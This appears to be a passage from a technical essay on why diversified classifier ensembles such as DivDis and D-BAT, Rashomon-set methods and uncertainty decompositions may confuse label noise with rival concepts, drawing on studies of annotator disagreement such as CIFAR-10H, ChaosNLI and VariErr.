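DivDis and D-BAT train with cross-entropy, which depends on how confident a head is as well as on which class it prefers. If a head gives label 1 the probability q, its expected cross-entropy at x is −η log q − (1 − η) log(1 − q). This is lowest when q equals η, and any other q adds

η log(η/q) + (1 − η) log((1 − η)/(1 − q)).

When the label is a coin flip, moving the prediction from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the expected log loss by only 0.02 nats, while moving it to 0.9 raises it by 0.51. The next table compares barely changing the vote, which only requires the prediction to reach 0.5, with confidently predicting the less likely class.

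| Label probability η(x) | Extra error from the less likely answer | Share of inputs that one point of extra error buys | Extra cross-entropy at q = 0.5 | Extra cross-entropy at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 1% | 0.64 | 2.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 1.25% | 0.37 | 1.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 2.5% | 0.08 | 1.03 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.005 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0 | all of them | 0 | 0.51 |

*Cross-entropy is in nats, compared with a head that predicts η(x) exactly.*

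Changing which label a head favors raises the expected loss less than a hundredth as much at η = 0.55 as at η = 0.99. If two heads confidently contradict each other on inputs similar to the source data, the loss rises sharply, even where both labels are equally likely. But the source data contain nothing similar to the cow in the desert, so two heads can contradict each other there with full confidence without raising the source loss.

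A score based on probabilities should mislead less than a count of votes. Suppose that two heads give a blurred photograph probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 of being a camel, and give a photograph of a cow in a desert probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. Their votes differ on both pictures, but the distance that DivDis uses to choose its queries is 0.9 for the desert cow and 0.2 for the blurred photograph. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, complain more generally that many measures of disagreement rely on hard labels and so discard the information that the models' confidence could add.

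This protection depends on heads being unsure when the label is unpredictable. The calculation assumes that a head sees many labels for each kind of input and learns to predict their average. A network trained until it fits every recorded label doesn't learn this average, because the loss on a single label is lowest when the network predicts that label with certainty. Two heads that memorised different neighbours of a blurred picture might give it 0.05 and 0.95, and the picture would then rank as high as the desert cow.

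### What the diversity terms reward

The heads' behaviour also depends on how much the training objective pays for each disagreement. For two classes, D-BAT's agreement term at one target input is

−log [ q₁(1 − q₂) + (1 − q₁)q₂ ],

where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to label 1. The expression in brackets is the chance that labels drawn from the two predictions would differ. If the first model says 0.5, the bracket equals 0.5 whatever the second model does, so disagreement earns nothing. If the first model says 0.6, moving the second from 0.6 to 0.4 lowers the term by just 0.08. If the first says 0.95, moving the second from 0.95 to 0.05 lowers it by 2.25.

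D-BAT therefore gains little from disagreement on blurred photographs if its first model's predictions for them are suitably uncertain. But if the first model has memorised noise and predicts 0.95, the second gets the full reward for predicting 0.05. When η is 0.5, both predictions have the same expected loss, so disagreeing does not increase the second model's average loss on the labels.

The penalty in DivDis is the mutual information between two heads across the target set. Suppose that each head calls half of the target pictures "camel", that both are fully confident, and that they contradict each other on a share d of the pictures, equally often in each direction. The penalty is then

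log 2 + d log d + (1 − d) log(1 − d).

The penalty is 0.69 nats when the heads never disagree, 0.37 when they disagree on a tenth of the pictures, and zero when they disagree on half. Disagreement on the first tenth removes almost half of the penalty, so a modest number of noisy inputs can lower it substantially.

For example, suppose that a tenth of both the source and the target pictures are so blurred that their labels are coin flips, and that both heads sort all the others by animal. If both heads answer 0.5 on every blurred picture, the penalty is 0.49. (In Lee and colleagues' code, two predictions of 0.5 count as half a disagreement.) If one head instead answers 0.9 and the other 0.1 on half of the blurred pictures, and they swap answers on the rest, the penalty falls to 0.41. Lee and colleagues multiply the penalty by 10 in most of their experiments, so its contribution to the objective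 falls by about 0.85, while the two source losses together rise by only 0.10. Confident disagreement on noise therefore lowers the objective, even though both heads have learned the same concept.

With a weight that large, the heads would also gain by disagreeing on some clear pictures. Source accuracy would then drop, which the user would notice and could correct by reducing the weight. Lee and colleagues recommend choosing the weights by accuracy on held-out source data, which closely tracked target accuracy in their tests on bird pictures. But source accuracy hardly changes when heads disagree on inputs whose labels are effectively random, so tuning the weights this way would leave the disagreement caused by noise in place.

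Learning a rival concept is a better way to reduce the penalty when the target data contain enough inputs that distinguish it from the intended concept. If half of the target pictures show an animal on the "wrong" background, a head that classifies by animal and a head that classifies by background already have a penalty of zero, so disagreeing on blurred photographs would not lower it. If only a fifth of the pictures do, the penalty is still 0.19 after the heads have learned both concepts, and disagreeing on blurred photographs is the easiest way to reduce it further.

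Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that DivDis and D-BAT work best on different mixes of target data. They joined pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of vehicles, so that in the source data every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck. DivDis worked best when the unlabelled target pairs were random, and D-BAT when every pair was reversed (0 with a truck, 1 with a car). On other mixes, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. These results match the methods' objectives, since DivDis rewards independence and D-BAT rewards total disagreement. In a target set with equal numbers of all four combinations, D-BAT would still reward further disagreement after finding both concepts.

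Benoit and colleagues did not add label noise, so this section infers the role of noisy inputs from the two formulas. They also found no meaningful improvement from training more than two hypotheses. Extra heads could make the noise problem worse, because a head with no further concept to learn can differ from the others only on inputs where disagreeing adds little to its loss.

### How label noise enlarges the near-optimal set

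So far the noise has been confined to particular inputs. Random mislabelling makes disagreement cheaper everywhere. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, start from a simple identity. If a model has error L on the original labels and each label is then flipped with probability ρ, its expected error is

(1 − 2ρ)L + ρ.

Flipping labels at rate ρ raises every model's expected error but multiplies the gaps between models by 1 − 2ρ. Suppose an animal classifier has an error of 2 per cent and a background classifier has an error of 7 per cent, because a few source cows stand on sand. After 20 per cent of the labels are flipped, the expected errors are 21.2 and 24.2 per cent. The gap has fallen from five points to three, so a tolerance of three points, which excluded the background classifier before, now just admits it. On average, flipping labels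 at rate ρ has the same effect as widening the tolerance from θ to θ/(1 − 2ρ).

Noise can therefore bring back a rival concept that clean labels would have ruled out. It also admits models that differ only in which inputs they get wrong. Semenova and colleagues wanted to explain why simple models often do as well as complicated ones, so they studied the size and variety of the whole set of near-optimal models. They call a model's list of predictions on the n source examples its pattern. Pattern diversity is the average share of examples on which two patterns from the near-optimal set differ, counting each distinct pattern once, however many models produce it.

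If aᵢ is the share of patterns that give example i its recorded label, two patterns drawn at random differ on that example with probability 2aᵢ(1 − aᵢ). Averaging gives

pattern diversity = (1/n) · Σ 2aᵢ(1 − aᵢ).

This has the same form as the disagreement formula for single-neighbour classifiers, with aᵢ in place of the label probability. An example contributes most when half the patterns get it right and nothing when they all agree.

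Models that rarely err cannot disagree much on the source data. Semenova and colleagues turn this into an upper bound. If the best model has error L̂ and the set admits models up to θ worse, then

pattern diversity ≤ 2(L̂ + θ)(1 − L̂ − θ) + 2θ.

The proof relies on every admitted model being right on at least a fraction 1 − L̂ − θ of the examples, so the average of the aᵢ must be at least that high. For a given average, diversity is greatest when the errors are spread evenly over the examples. With L̂ = 0.02 and θ = 0.03, the bound is 0.16.

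They then prove that uniform label noise raises the bound if the best model's error is below one half without noise and its expected error with noise stays below one half minus θ. Under these conditions, noise increases the lowest expected error, which raises the bound. In the example above, flipping 20 per cent of the labels raises the bound from 0.16 to 0.43.

A higher upper bound allows more disagreement but does not guarantee any. For example, a family with only one model has zero pattern diversity at every noise level. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that they have no lower bound and rely on experiments for the rest of the argument.

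In their main experiment, Semenova and colleagues used 12 tabular datasets and decision trees of depth 4, a family small enough for a program to list every tree in the near-optimal set. They flipped up to 25 per cent of the labels, or less where the best tree's accuracy would otherwise have come too close to chance. At each noise level, they drew 25 noisy versions of the labels and listed the set again for each one. On average, the numbers of trees and distinct patterns rose with noise. Pattern diversity also tended to rise in ten of the datasets, but stayed about the same in FICO (credit records) and Bar (coupons for bars). They think this is probably because the labels in these two datasets were already noisy. In a smaller experiment with linear models and up to 15 per cent noise, diversity again tended to rise.

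These trees were not trained to disagree, so the experiment measures the variety available to a diversity objective, which would presumably select members that are further apart than average. The experiment also measures disagreement on source examples, whereas DivDis and D-BAT compare heads on target data. This difference matters because the animal classifier and the background classifier have identical patterns on the original cow and camel pictures, so their pattern diversity is zero.

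*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noise in the world causes many good models to exist, and that problems without noise may have fewer. That may be true when models are compared on data like their training data. But noise-free labels don't necessarily determine a single concept, as the cow and camel pictures show.

### Sixteen labels spent on coin flips

Noisy inputs can also lead DivDis to choose the wrong head. Suppose two heads give opposite answers to all sixteen queries that DivDis sends to a person. Exactly one head is right on each query, so the choice depends on which head is right more often.

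If every query is a coin flip, the head with the intended concept wins each round with probability one half. The probability of an eight-all tie is

C(16, 8) / 2¹⁶ = 12,870 / 65,536 = 19.6%.

The other 80.4 per cent is split equally, so the wrong head wins outright 40.2 per cent of the time. The labels are useless, even though the annotator may have answered every query as well as anyone could.

Now suppose that four of the sixteen are desert cows with correct labels. The intended head wins those four rounds for certain and X of the other twelve. The wrong head wins 12 − X, which exceeds 4 + X only if X is 3 or less. The probability of that is

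[C(12, 0) + C(12, 1) + C(12, 2) + C(12, 3)] / 2¹² = (1 + 12 + 66 + 220) / 4,096 = 7.3%.

| Informative queries out of 16 | Wrong head wins | Tie | Intended head wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% | 19.6% | 40.2% |
| 2 | 21.2% | 18.3% | 60.5% |
| 4 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 80.6% |
| 6 | 1.1% | 4.4% | 94.5% |
| 8 | 0% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

*The remaining queries are coin flips, and the informative ones have correct labels.*

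Choosing the right pictures matters more here than labelling them perfectly. A few informative queries make the choice of head fairly safe, and random labelling errors do little harm if the queries are well chosen. If all sixteen queries are desert cows and the annotator mislabels each one with probability 0.2, the wrong head wins only about 0.15 per cent of the time.

Lee and colleagues prove a general guarantee for labels drawn at random from the target data. With N heads, and a gap of Δ between the error rates of the best head and the next best, it is enough to collect

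2 · log(2N/δ) / Δ²

labels to pick the best head with probability at least 1 − δ. The same argument applies to a random sample of the inputs on which two heads disagree. If a share s of those inputs is informative and the rest are coin flips, the gap Δ is equal to s. For 95 per cent confidence, the guarantee asks for about 9 labels when s is 1, 35 when it is one half, and 140 when it is one quarter. These figures are cautious, as the table suggests, but halving the informative share quadruples the number of labels.

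The calculations take the share of coin flips among the queries as given, but in practice it depends on the ranking. With well-calibrated heads, the desert cows should fill the top of the list and the user would see few coin flips. The risk is greatest when the heads have memorised noise, when the target data contain few inputs that separate the concepts, or when there is no rival concept to find. In the last case there is no wrong head to choose, but the user has used sixteen labels and may believe that they settled something.

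### Active learning with near-optimal trees

Active learning faces the same problem, because it also uses its limited labels on inputs where models disagree. In one version, query by committee, a program trains several models, asks for the label of the input on which their votes are most evenly split, retrains, and repeats. In *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning*, Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick (2025) propose UNREAL, whose committee is drawn from the set of near-optimal decision trees, with one tree for each distinct pattern of predictions. They argue that disagreement among good models is more likely to reflect genuine uncertainty than noise.

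The argument is sound for one kind of spurious disagreement. The usual committee is a random forest, in which each tree is trained on a random sample of the data and chooses each split from a random subset of the features. Some of these trees are poor. *REALITrees* (2026), which also builds committees from near-optimal trees, uses simulated data in which only two of 20 features are informative, and notes that members of a forest often miss the signal by chance. If a tree considers four random features at a split, there is a 63 per cent chance that neither informative feature is among them. A tree that relies on irrelevant features may misclassify clear inputs, which greatly lowers its accuracy. Restricting the committee to near-optimal trees would therefore remove many such trees.

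The restriction cannot remove disagreement on inputs whose labels are nearly random, because a tree can predict either label and lose almost no accuracy. UNREAL's score makes this worse because it is the entropy of the votes, which is highest when the committee splits evenly and ignores how confident each tree is. One more label for a blurred photograph won't settle how to classify the next one, so the program may keep requesting labels for blurred photographs. Nguyen and colleagues cite the finding that label noise makes the near-optimal set more varied, and treat the extra variety as a set of equally valid explanations. The calculation of lost accuracy suggests that much of this variety consists of arbitrary choices about unpredictable inputs, though some of it may reflect valid explanations.

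Nguyen and colleagues compared UNREAL with query by committee using random forests, and with labelling examples chosen at random, on five datasets. UNREAL and a variant that keeps duplicate trees consistently did better than the forests, by up to 20 per cent on MONK-1, an artificial dataset whose labels follow a fixed rule. Nguyen and colleagues describe COMPAS (criminal reoffending) and Bar7 (also about coupons) as the noisiest datasets. Bar7 was the only one on which the advantage did not generally widen as labels accumulated, and it had just fifteen runs. The results show that good committees choose useful examples to label, but they are weak evidence that these committees can detect noise, because the datasets differ in many other ways and the experiments did not vary the noise within any of them.

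The tolerance also affected performance. On Bar7, the accuracy of the combined trees rose as the tolerance grew to 0.016 and then fell. Nguyen and colleagues advise using such a curve to choose the tolerance, and setting it slightly above the value at the peak if labelled data are scarce. The choice would be harder for a user looking for rival concepts. A wider tolerance may be needed to admit a concept that fits noisy labels slightly less well, but it also lets every model disagree more on inputs whose labels are close to random.

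### The missing experiment

No published test of DivDis or D-BAT appears to use source data with deliberately flipped labels. The closest test is Lee and colleagues' toy task, which had one noisy axis and always contained two concepts.

The simulation in *REALITrees* could be adapted for this purpose. It flips between 5 and 45 per cent of the labels, and the experimenter knows which two features matter. Adding a feature that copies an informative one throughout the source data but varies independently in the target data would create a rival concept. Training the same heads with and without the copied feature, at each noise level, would show how much disagreement comes from the rival concept and how much occurs without it. To test the earlier calculation as well, the experimenter could concentrate the flips on a known tenth of the inputs and check whether the heads disagree more there.

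## When annotators disagree, is it noise or a difference of concept?

Annotators can disagree because they define a label differently. Suppose half of them call an alpaca a camel because it belongs to the camel family, and the other half don't because it has no hump. Both definitions fit every clear picture of a cow or a camel, so only the alpaca shows that the labels could stand for either. The calculations so far treated annotators as interchangeable and each label as a random draw with probability η(x), so they don't distinguish the alpaca from a blurred photograph with η(x) = 0.5. The split vote on the alpaca is direct evidence of concept ambiguity, which is lost if someone replaces it with the majority label or deletes the picture as noisy.

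### Slips, unclear inputs and different concepts

Annotator disagreement can come from slips, unclear inputs or different concepts. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), an interview study with researchers about the labels they collect, has separate questions about annotators who broke the written guidelines, vague guidelines that allowed several correct labels, and labels whose acceptability depended on who the annotator was. Vague guidelines and differences between people can both lead to rival concepts, but clarifying the guidelines affects them differently. A rule that alpacas count as camels will probably end the disagreement, but annotators may follow a rule that a certain joke is offensive without changing their minds.

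Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model from survey research and psychological testing. They treat the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t as a function of

μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ and σᵢⱼₜ.

Here μⱼ is the shared interpretation of the item, δᵢⱼ is the annotator's own stable departure from it, and βⱼ is the item's difficulty. ρᵢ stands for the annotator's general habits, such as strictness, and σᵢⱼₜ for passing lapses. One round of labelling can't separate δ from σ, because a stable departure and a lapse both show up as one dissenting vote.

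Asking the same person to label the data again helps distinguish noise from a difference of concept. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), one annotator sorted images by how much cloud hid the view, relabelled 232 of them three months later, and changed 54 per cent of those labels. Yet of the 161 images that received a visibility class both times, 94 per cent stayed within one class of the original. This person seems to have had a stable idea of visibility but no fixed boundary between neighbouring classes. Two people could disagree just as often without having different concepts.

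When a crowd of volunteers voted on the images the same annotator had labelled "cloudy", 59 per cent of the votes were for "obscured" and only 21 per cent were for "cloudy". Random errors around a shared boundary should not favour one label so strongly, so the crowd probably placed the boundary somewhere else.

### Fifty-one votes on every picture

CIFAR-10H contains many people's labels for each of the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues had 2,571 people each sort 200 pictures into the ten classes. An obvious picture appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers excluded the 14 people who scored below 75 per cent on these. That left 511,400 labels, about 51 per picture.

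Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, since people rarely disagree about sharp pictures of distinct objects. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) describes the ambiguous pictures as typically low-resolution and says they could plausibly show several classes. Most of the serious disagreement in CIFAR-10H therefore seems to come from unclear pictures.

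How common disagreement is depends on how it is defined. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, find that people disagree on 64 per cent of the pictures, but they count a picture as disputed if even one vote differs. If each person made a random error 2 per cent of the time, all 51 votes on a picture would agree with probability 0.98⁵¹, or 36 per cent, which is the share of unanimous pictures in the data.

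Slips alone could therefore explain how many pictures are contested, but not which classes people confuse. The runner-up votes tend to go to similar animals, such as cat and dog or deer and horse. Peterson and colleagues shuffled the labels' on-screen positions between participants, so stray clicks should have been spread over all ten classes. We can't tell from the votes alone exactly how much of the disagreement comes from slips and how much from unclear pictures.

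### A hundred opinions on a sentence

Language leaves more room for different concepts. In natural language inference, annotators read a premise and decide whether a hypothesis is definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each of 4,645 examples. About a third of the examples come from a related task, in which people choose the likelier of two explanations for an event. Nie and colleagues chose the other 3,113 from two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI, because only three of the five original annotators had agreed on the label.

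Nie and colleagues wanted to preserve disagreement, so they couldn't use it to identify careless workers. Instead, they mixed in examples on which more than 95 per cent of earlier annotators had agreed, and blocked anyone who got fewer than three quarters of these right.

The new majority label differed from the old one for 25 per cent of the SNLI examples and 32 per cent of the MNLI examples. These examples were hand-picked close cases, so the changes affect only about 4 and 5 per cent of the full development sets. In one example, three of the five original annotators had decided that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators answered "neutral". Other examples remained split, such as one asking whether a person gliding under a huge parachute is "falling to safety", for which 50 people chose entailment and 50 chose neutral.

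Nie and colleagues consider this kind of disagreement an intrinsic property of the population. As evidence, they report that a separate group of 100 people labelled a random sample of examples in nearly the same proportions. However, reproducible proportions do not show where a split comes from. If every annotator labelled the parachute example by tossing a coin, two groups of 100 would both divide roughly in half.

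### Asking annotators to judge their own labels

In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 of the MNLI examples in ChaosNLI. They gave each example as many labels as they thought right and explained each label in one sentence. At least a month later, they judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, their own included, made sense for its label, without being told who wrote it. *VariErr NLI* counts a label as an error if nobody who gave it still accepted their own explanation.

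The annotators gave 878 different labels to the 500 examples, and 129 of these (14.7 per cent) were errors. That left 749 valid labels, an average of 1.5 per example.

The published examples include all three sources of disagreement. One premise gives the price of newspaper preprints as perhaps "as low as 5 or 6 cents". One annotator apparently misread this and marked "can cost as much as $5" as entailed. Everyone, including that annotator, later rejected the label. In another example, Tommy brings a picture down "on his head", and it is unclear whose head is meant. One annotator gave two labels for this reason and later stood by both.

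The third example depends on what "savor" means. The premise is that students of human misery "can savor" its sadness, and the hypothesis is that they will be delighted to see it. In the second round, two annotators accepted only the explanation that savouring implies delight, and the other two accepted only the explanations that it might not. This resembles the alpaca example, although one sentence isn't enough to tell whether each pair would understand the word the same way elsewhere.

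How much of the variation counts as error depends on who decides. The annotators gave the 500 examples 878 labels, 378 more than one each. If every example keeps at least one label, self-judgement removes 129 of these extras, about a third. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report a stricter test, in which at least two of the other three annotators must accept an explanation. Only 642 labels pass, which removes 236 of the extras, or 62 per cent. All 500 examples were contested from the start, so neither figure applies to ordinary data.

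The stricter test can remove evidence of rival concepts. Annotators may reject a colleague's label because it is a mistake or because they do not share the concept behind it. In the savouring example, the test deletes "entailment", even though two of the four annotators accepted it in the second round. Self-judgement can instead keep wrong labels, because people sometimes stand by their mistakes.

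A label's rarity is not a reliable sign that it is wrong. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how few of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators had chosen them. The average precision, which measures how well a ranking puts errors at the top, was 32.5 per cent, compared with 14.7 per cent for a random order.

Chew and colleagues used the second-round judgements to test whether annotators form camps. In their model, the log-odds that judge k accepts annotator i's label for item j are

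α + (annotator i) + (judge k) + (item j) + (pair i, k).

If people disagree mainly because some items are hard, the item term should vary most. If they form camps, the pair term should vary a lot, because members of a camp accept each other's explanations. The estimated variances were 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for annotators.

Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is closer to having several individual truths than a single shared one. Their figures seem to support a weaker conclusion. The largest variance reflects how strict the judges were, and judges can differ in strictness without differing in concept. The variance for pairs is only a quarter of that for items. The 16 pairs also include each annotator judging their own work, so some of the pair variance may come from people favouring their own explanations. Chew and colleagues caution that shared training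 or a shared shortcut could also produce camps.

### Preferences with hidden context

Developers of language models often collect people's choices between pairs of answers. They train a reward model on these choices to score answers, then train the language model to favour high-scoring ones. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as information that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input.

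Hidden context can come from four sources: facts only the annotator can observe, datasets that combine several objectives, people with different preferences, and irrational or noisy judgement. Noisy judgement resembles slips in image labelling. When objectives or preferences differ, annotators are applying different criteria.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises applicants to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that these users make up 80 per cent of the total. A standard reward model assumes that people choose answer a over answer b with probability

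e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

where u is the score. From a large number of choices between an answer that mentions the grant and one that does not, it learns a gap of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, in favour of leaving the grant out. It would learn exactly the same gap if every user preferred that answer but pressed the wrong button 20 per cent of the time. The scores therefore do not reveal whether a fifth of the users have different needs or everyone sometimes makes mistakes.

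For larger sets of answers, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned scores rank answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, a fully flexible model and equally frequent comparisons of all pairs. Borda count does not reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose that mentioning the grant benefits each low-income student by 10 units and harms each of the others by 1 unit. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but the answer with the grant still loses because 80% of students prefer the one without it.

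"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proposes learning a distribution of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. The researchers tested this method on a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The method detected the conflict without access to the instructions behind each choice. The researchers already knew that the annotators had followed two criteria, but a wide distribution alone does not prove that annotators did so. It can reflect any hidden context, which the paper defines as information that affects annotators' choices but is unavailable to the model, and this includes random errors of judgement.

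### Do ensembles disagree where people do?

An ordinary ensemble is unlikely to reproduce a split between annotators' concepts. If its members train on everyone's votes together, each should learn that an alpaca is a camel with probability of about one half, so they will agree. If they train on majority labels, they will all learn the majority's answer. Any remaining disagreement comes from sampling error, memorisation or the randomness of training.

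Singh and Pakrashi compared human votes with the predictions of eight image networks from three design families. On CIFAR-10H, all eight networks agreed on 78 per cent of the pictures that divided people, and on 93 per cent of those that did not. But there were 51 human votes per picture and only eight network votes. If each vote has a 2 per cent chance of differing from the usual answer, 51 voters will be divided on 64 per cent of pictures and eight voters on 15 per cent. The networks were divided on 16.5 per cent, so much of the apparent difference between people and networks may come from the number of voters.

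The facial-expression dataset FER+ allows a fairer comparison because it has at most ten votes per face. People disagreed on 72 per cent of the faces and the networks on 44 per cent. Singh and Pakrashi also measured how evenly votes were split among people and among networks, and found a rank correlation between the two of 0.32 for CIFAR-10H and 0.42 for FER+. The average uncertainty of the individual networks followed human disagreement more closely, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.57. One would expect this if human disagreement appears mainly as uncertainty within each network and less as disagreement between networks.

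The correlations are lower still for subjective text. In *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025) trained three kinds of language model on majority labels for emotion, sentiment and hate speech, and compared the models' uncertainty with the entropy of the annotators' votes. Deep ensembles did best on emotion and sentiment, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.21, compared with 0.08 for single models on both tasks. On hate speech, the ensembles reached only 0.07, and Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats one network's prediction with random parts switched off, reached 0.08.

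Even models that Alies and colleagues trained on the full distribution of votes reached only 0.29 to 0.38. The small number of votes is probably part of the problem, because texts had only about three to six each on average. Three votes on a yes-or-no question can only be unanimous or two to one, which is a crude measure of ambiguity. Like Kirscher and colleagues, Alies and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the averaged prediction rather than by disagreement between members, so their results do not show that members disagreed on the same texts as the annotators.

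One way to make the members differ as people do is to train each of them on one annotator's labels. Cui, Huang and Abeynayake (2026), in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*, compared this with training on the labels of randomly chosen annotators, using four datasets of abusive or offensive text. They then learned a weight w for each member by minimising an objective that includes

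s · (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖₗ wₖwₗ |fₖ(xᵢ) − fₗ(xᵢ)|,

where the bars stand for the total difference between two members' predicted probabilities. Setting s to −1 rewards disagreement, as DivDis does, while setting it to +1 discourages disagreement.

Neither rewarding nor discouraging disagreement was always better. In one version of the method, rewarding it gave predictions that better fitted the annotators' votes on misogyny in Arabic posts. Discouraging it worked better for posts about Brexit, few of which were hateful. Cui and colleagues choose the setting that performs best on validation data labelled by several annotators. A DivDis user with one label per input would not have such data.

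Ensemble members each trained on one annotator's labels came closest to the annotators' vote shares on the two datasets with six and eight annotators, though one of the margins was tiny. They did worse than members trained on random annotators' labels where 670 annotators had shared the work and where there were only three. Cui and colleagues suggest that the approach works when each annotator has labelled enough texts to show a stable view. They acknowledge that their method does not distinguish real differences of interpretation from artefacts of sparse or inconsistent labelling.

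### Evidence that would settle a particular case

Researchers such as Nie, Cui and their colleagues regard most label variation as information worth keeping, because a single label misrepresents a question on which people persistently differ. Others attribute much of the variation to error, especially on difficult examples. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36 per cent of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that are difficult for classifiers, have wrong labels, or 44 per cent after correcting for wrong labels that its annotator missed. Both figures are rough because they depend partly on one volunteer's judgement.

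Weber-Genzel and colleagues found a good deal of both noise and conceptual difference, so a general preference for keeping or removing variation won't settle a particular case. Storing every vote with an anonymous annotator code is safer, because majority labels are easy to compute later but don't reveal which groups of annotators share a concept.

The most useful evidence is whether each person's labels are consistent across inputs. Suppose each annotator sees ten different alpacas and says whether each one is a camel. If they are all guessing, the chance that a given annotator gives the same answer all ten times is 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or 0.2 per cent. If half of them go by zoological family and half by humps, nearly every annotator will give the same answer all ten times. The total vote is close to even in both cases.

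An annotator who always answers "cow" when unsure would also be consistent, so the test should include some blurred photographs. That habit would affect the blurred photographs too, while a rule about humps would affect only pictures clear enough to show whether the animal has a hump.

| Test | Slip | Unclear input | Different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the same person the same input again | The answer is usually corrected | The answer may change | The answer stays the same |
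| Show the same person similar inputs | Most answers are normal | Answers vary, or follow a habit | Answers follow a rule |
| Ask the person to review their explanation | They withdraw it | They may accept several answers | They stand by it |
| Provide a sharper picture or more context | Slips remain about as common | People begin to agree | The split remains |

*Expected results if only one cause is at work.*

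Some cases fit more than one column. Suppose the guidelines define camels by their humps, and an annotator who skipped that page labels every alpaca "camel". Those labels are errors by the guidelines, and the annotator would withdraw them after reading the page. But they also come from a coherent rival concept that fits all the ordinary pictures of cows and camels. A classifier trained only on those pictures, without the guidelines, could learn the same concept.

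## Can splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts tell the two causes apart?

Going back to the annotators takes time, and many datasets have one label per input and no record of who gave it. A quicker approach uses only the members' predicted probabilities. It splits the uncertainty about each input into an aleatoric part, which should be high for a blurred photograph, and an epistemic part, which should be high for a cow in the desert. The two parts add up exactly to the total, but whether they measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the members have learned.

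### Where the formula comes from

Suppose an ensemble has M members, member m gives class y the probability pₘ(y), and p̄(y) is the average of these probabilities over the members. The entropy of a prediction p, in bits, is H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). It is 0 when the prediction gives one class probability 1, and 1 when the prediction is split evenly between two classes.

Now imagine picking a member at random and drawing a label from its prediction. Someone who does not know which member it was faces an uncertainty of H(p̄) about the label. Someone who does know faces, on average, the mean of the members' own entropies. The difference is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, so

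H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + mutual information.

To see what the last term measures, write H(p̄) as −(1/M) Σₘ Σ_y pₘ(y) log₂ p̄(y), which is possible because p̄ is the average of the pₘ. Subtracting the members' average entropy leaves

mutual information = (1/M) Σₘ Σ_y pₘ(y) · log₂ [ pₘ(y) / p̄(y) ].

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of one member's prediction from the average prediction. It is zero when the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. Mutual information is therefore zero whenever all the members give the same probabilities, however uncertain that shared prediction is.

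By convention, the average entropy is the aleatoric estimate and the mutual information is the epistemic one. A single classifier cannot provide the split, because its prediction is also the average, so the mutual information is always zero. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about music, notes that the usual single-model scores therefore do not distinguish an ambiguous question from one that this model lacks the knowledge to answer.

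The next table applies the split to four ensembles. The total uncertainty is 1 bit in every row.

| Members' probabilities for "camel" | Possible cause | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | Blurred photograph, label probability learned exactly | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half 0.45, half 0.58 | Blurred photograph, label probability estimated from limited data | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Half 0.99, half 0.01 | Desert cow, members with rival concepts | 0.08 | 0.92 |
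| Half 0.95, half 0.05 | Blurred photograph, members that memorised different noisy labels | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The formula gives the result a user would want in the first three rows. In the second row the votes are split, but this barely raises the mutual information. The formula fails in the last row, where most of the uncertainty comes from noise but is assigned to the epistemic part.

A threshold between 0.71 and 0.92 would separate these examples, but it would not carry over to other data. If annotators flip 20 per cent of the source labels at random and every member learns this rate, a member that sorts by animal gives the desert cow a 0.2 probability of being labelled "camel", and a member that sorts by background gives it 0.8. The mutual information is then only 0.28 bits, and it falls to 0.03 bits if annotators flip 40 per cent of the labels. A rival concept is therefore hard to detect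 when members have learned the noise rate. When they have memorised the noisy labels instead, their disagreement looks like that caused by a rival concept.

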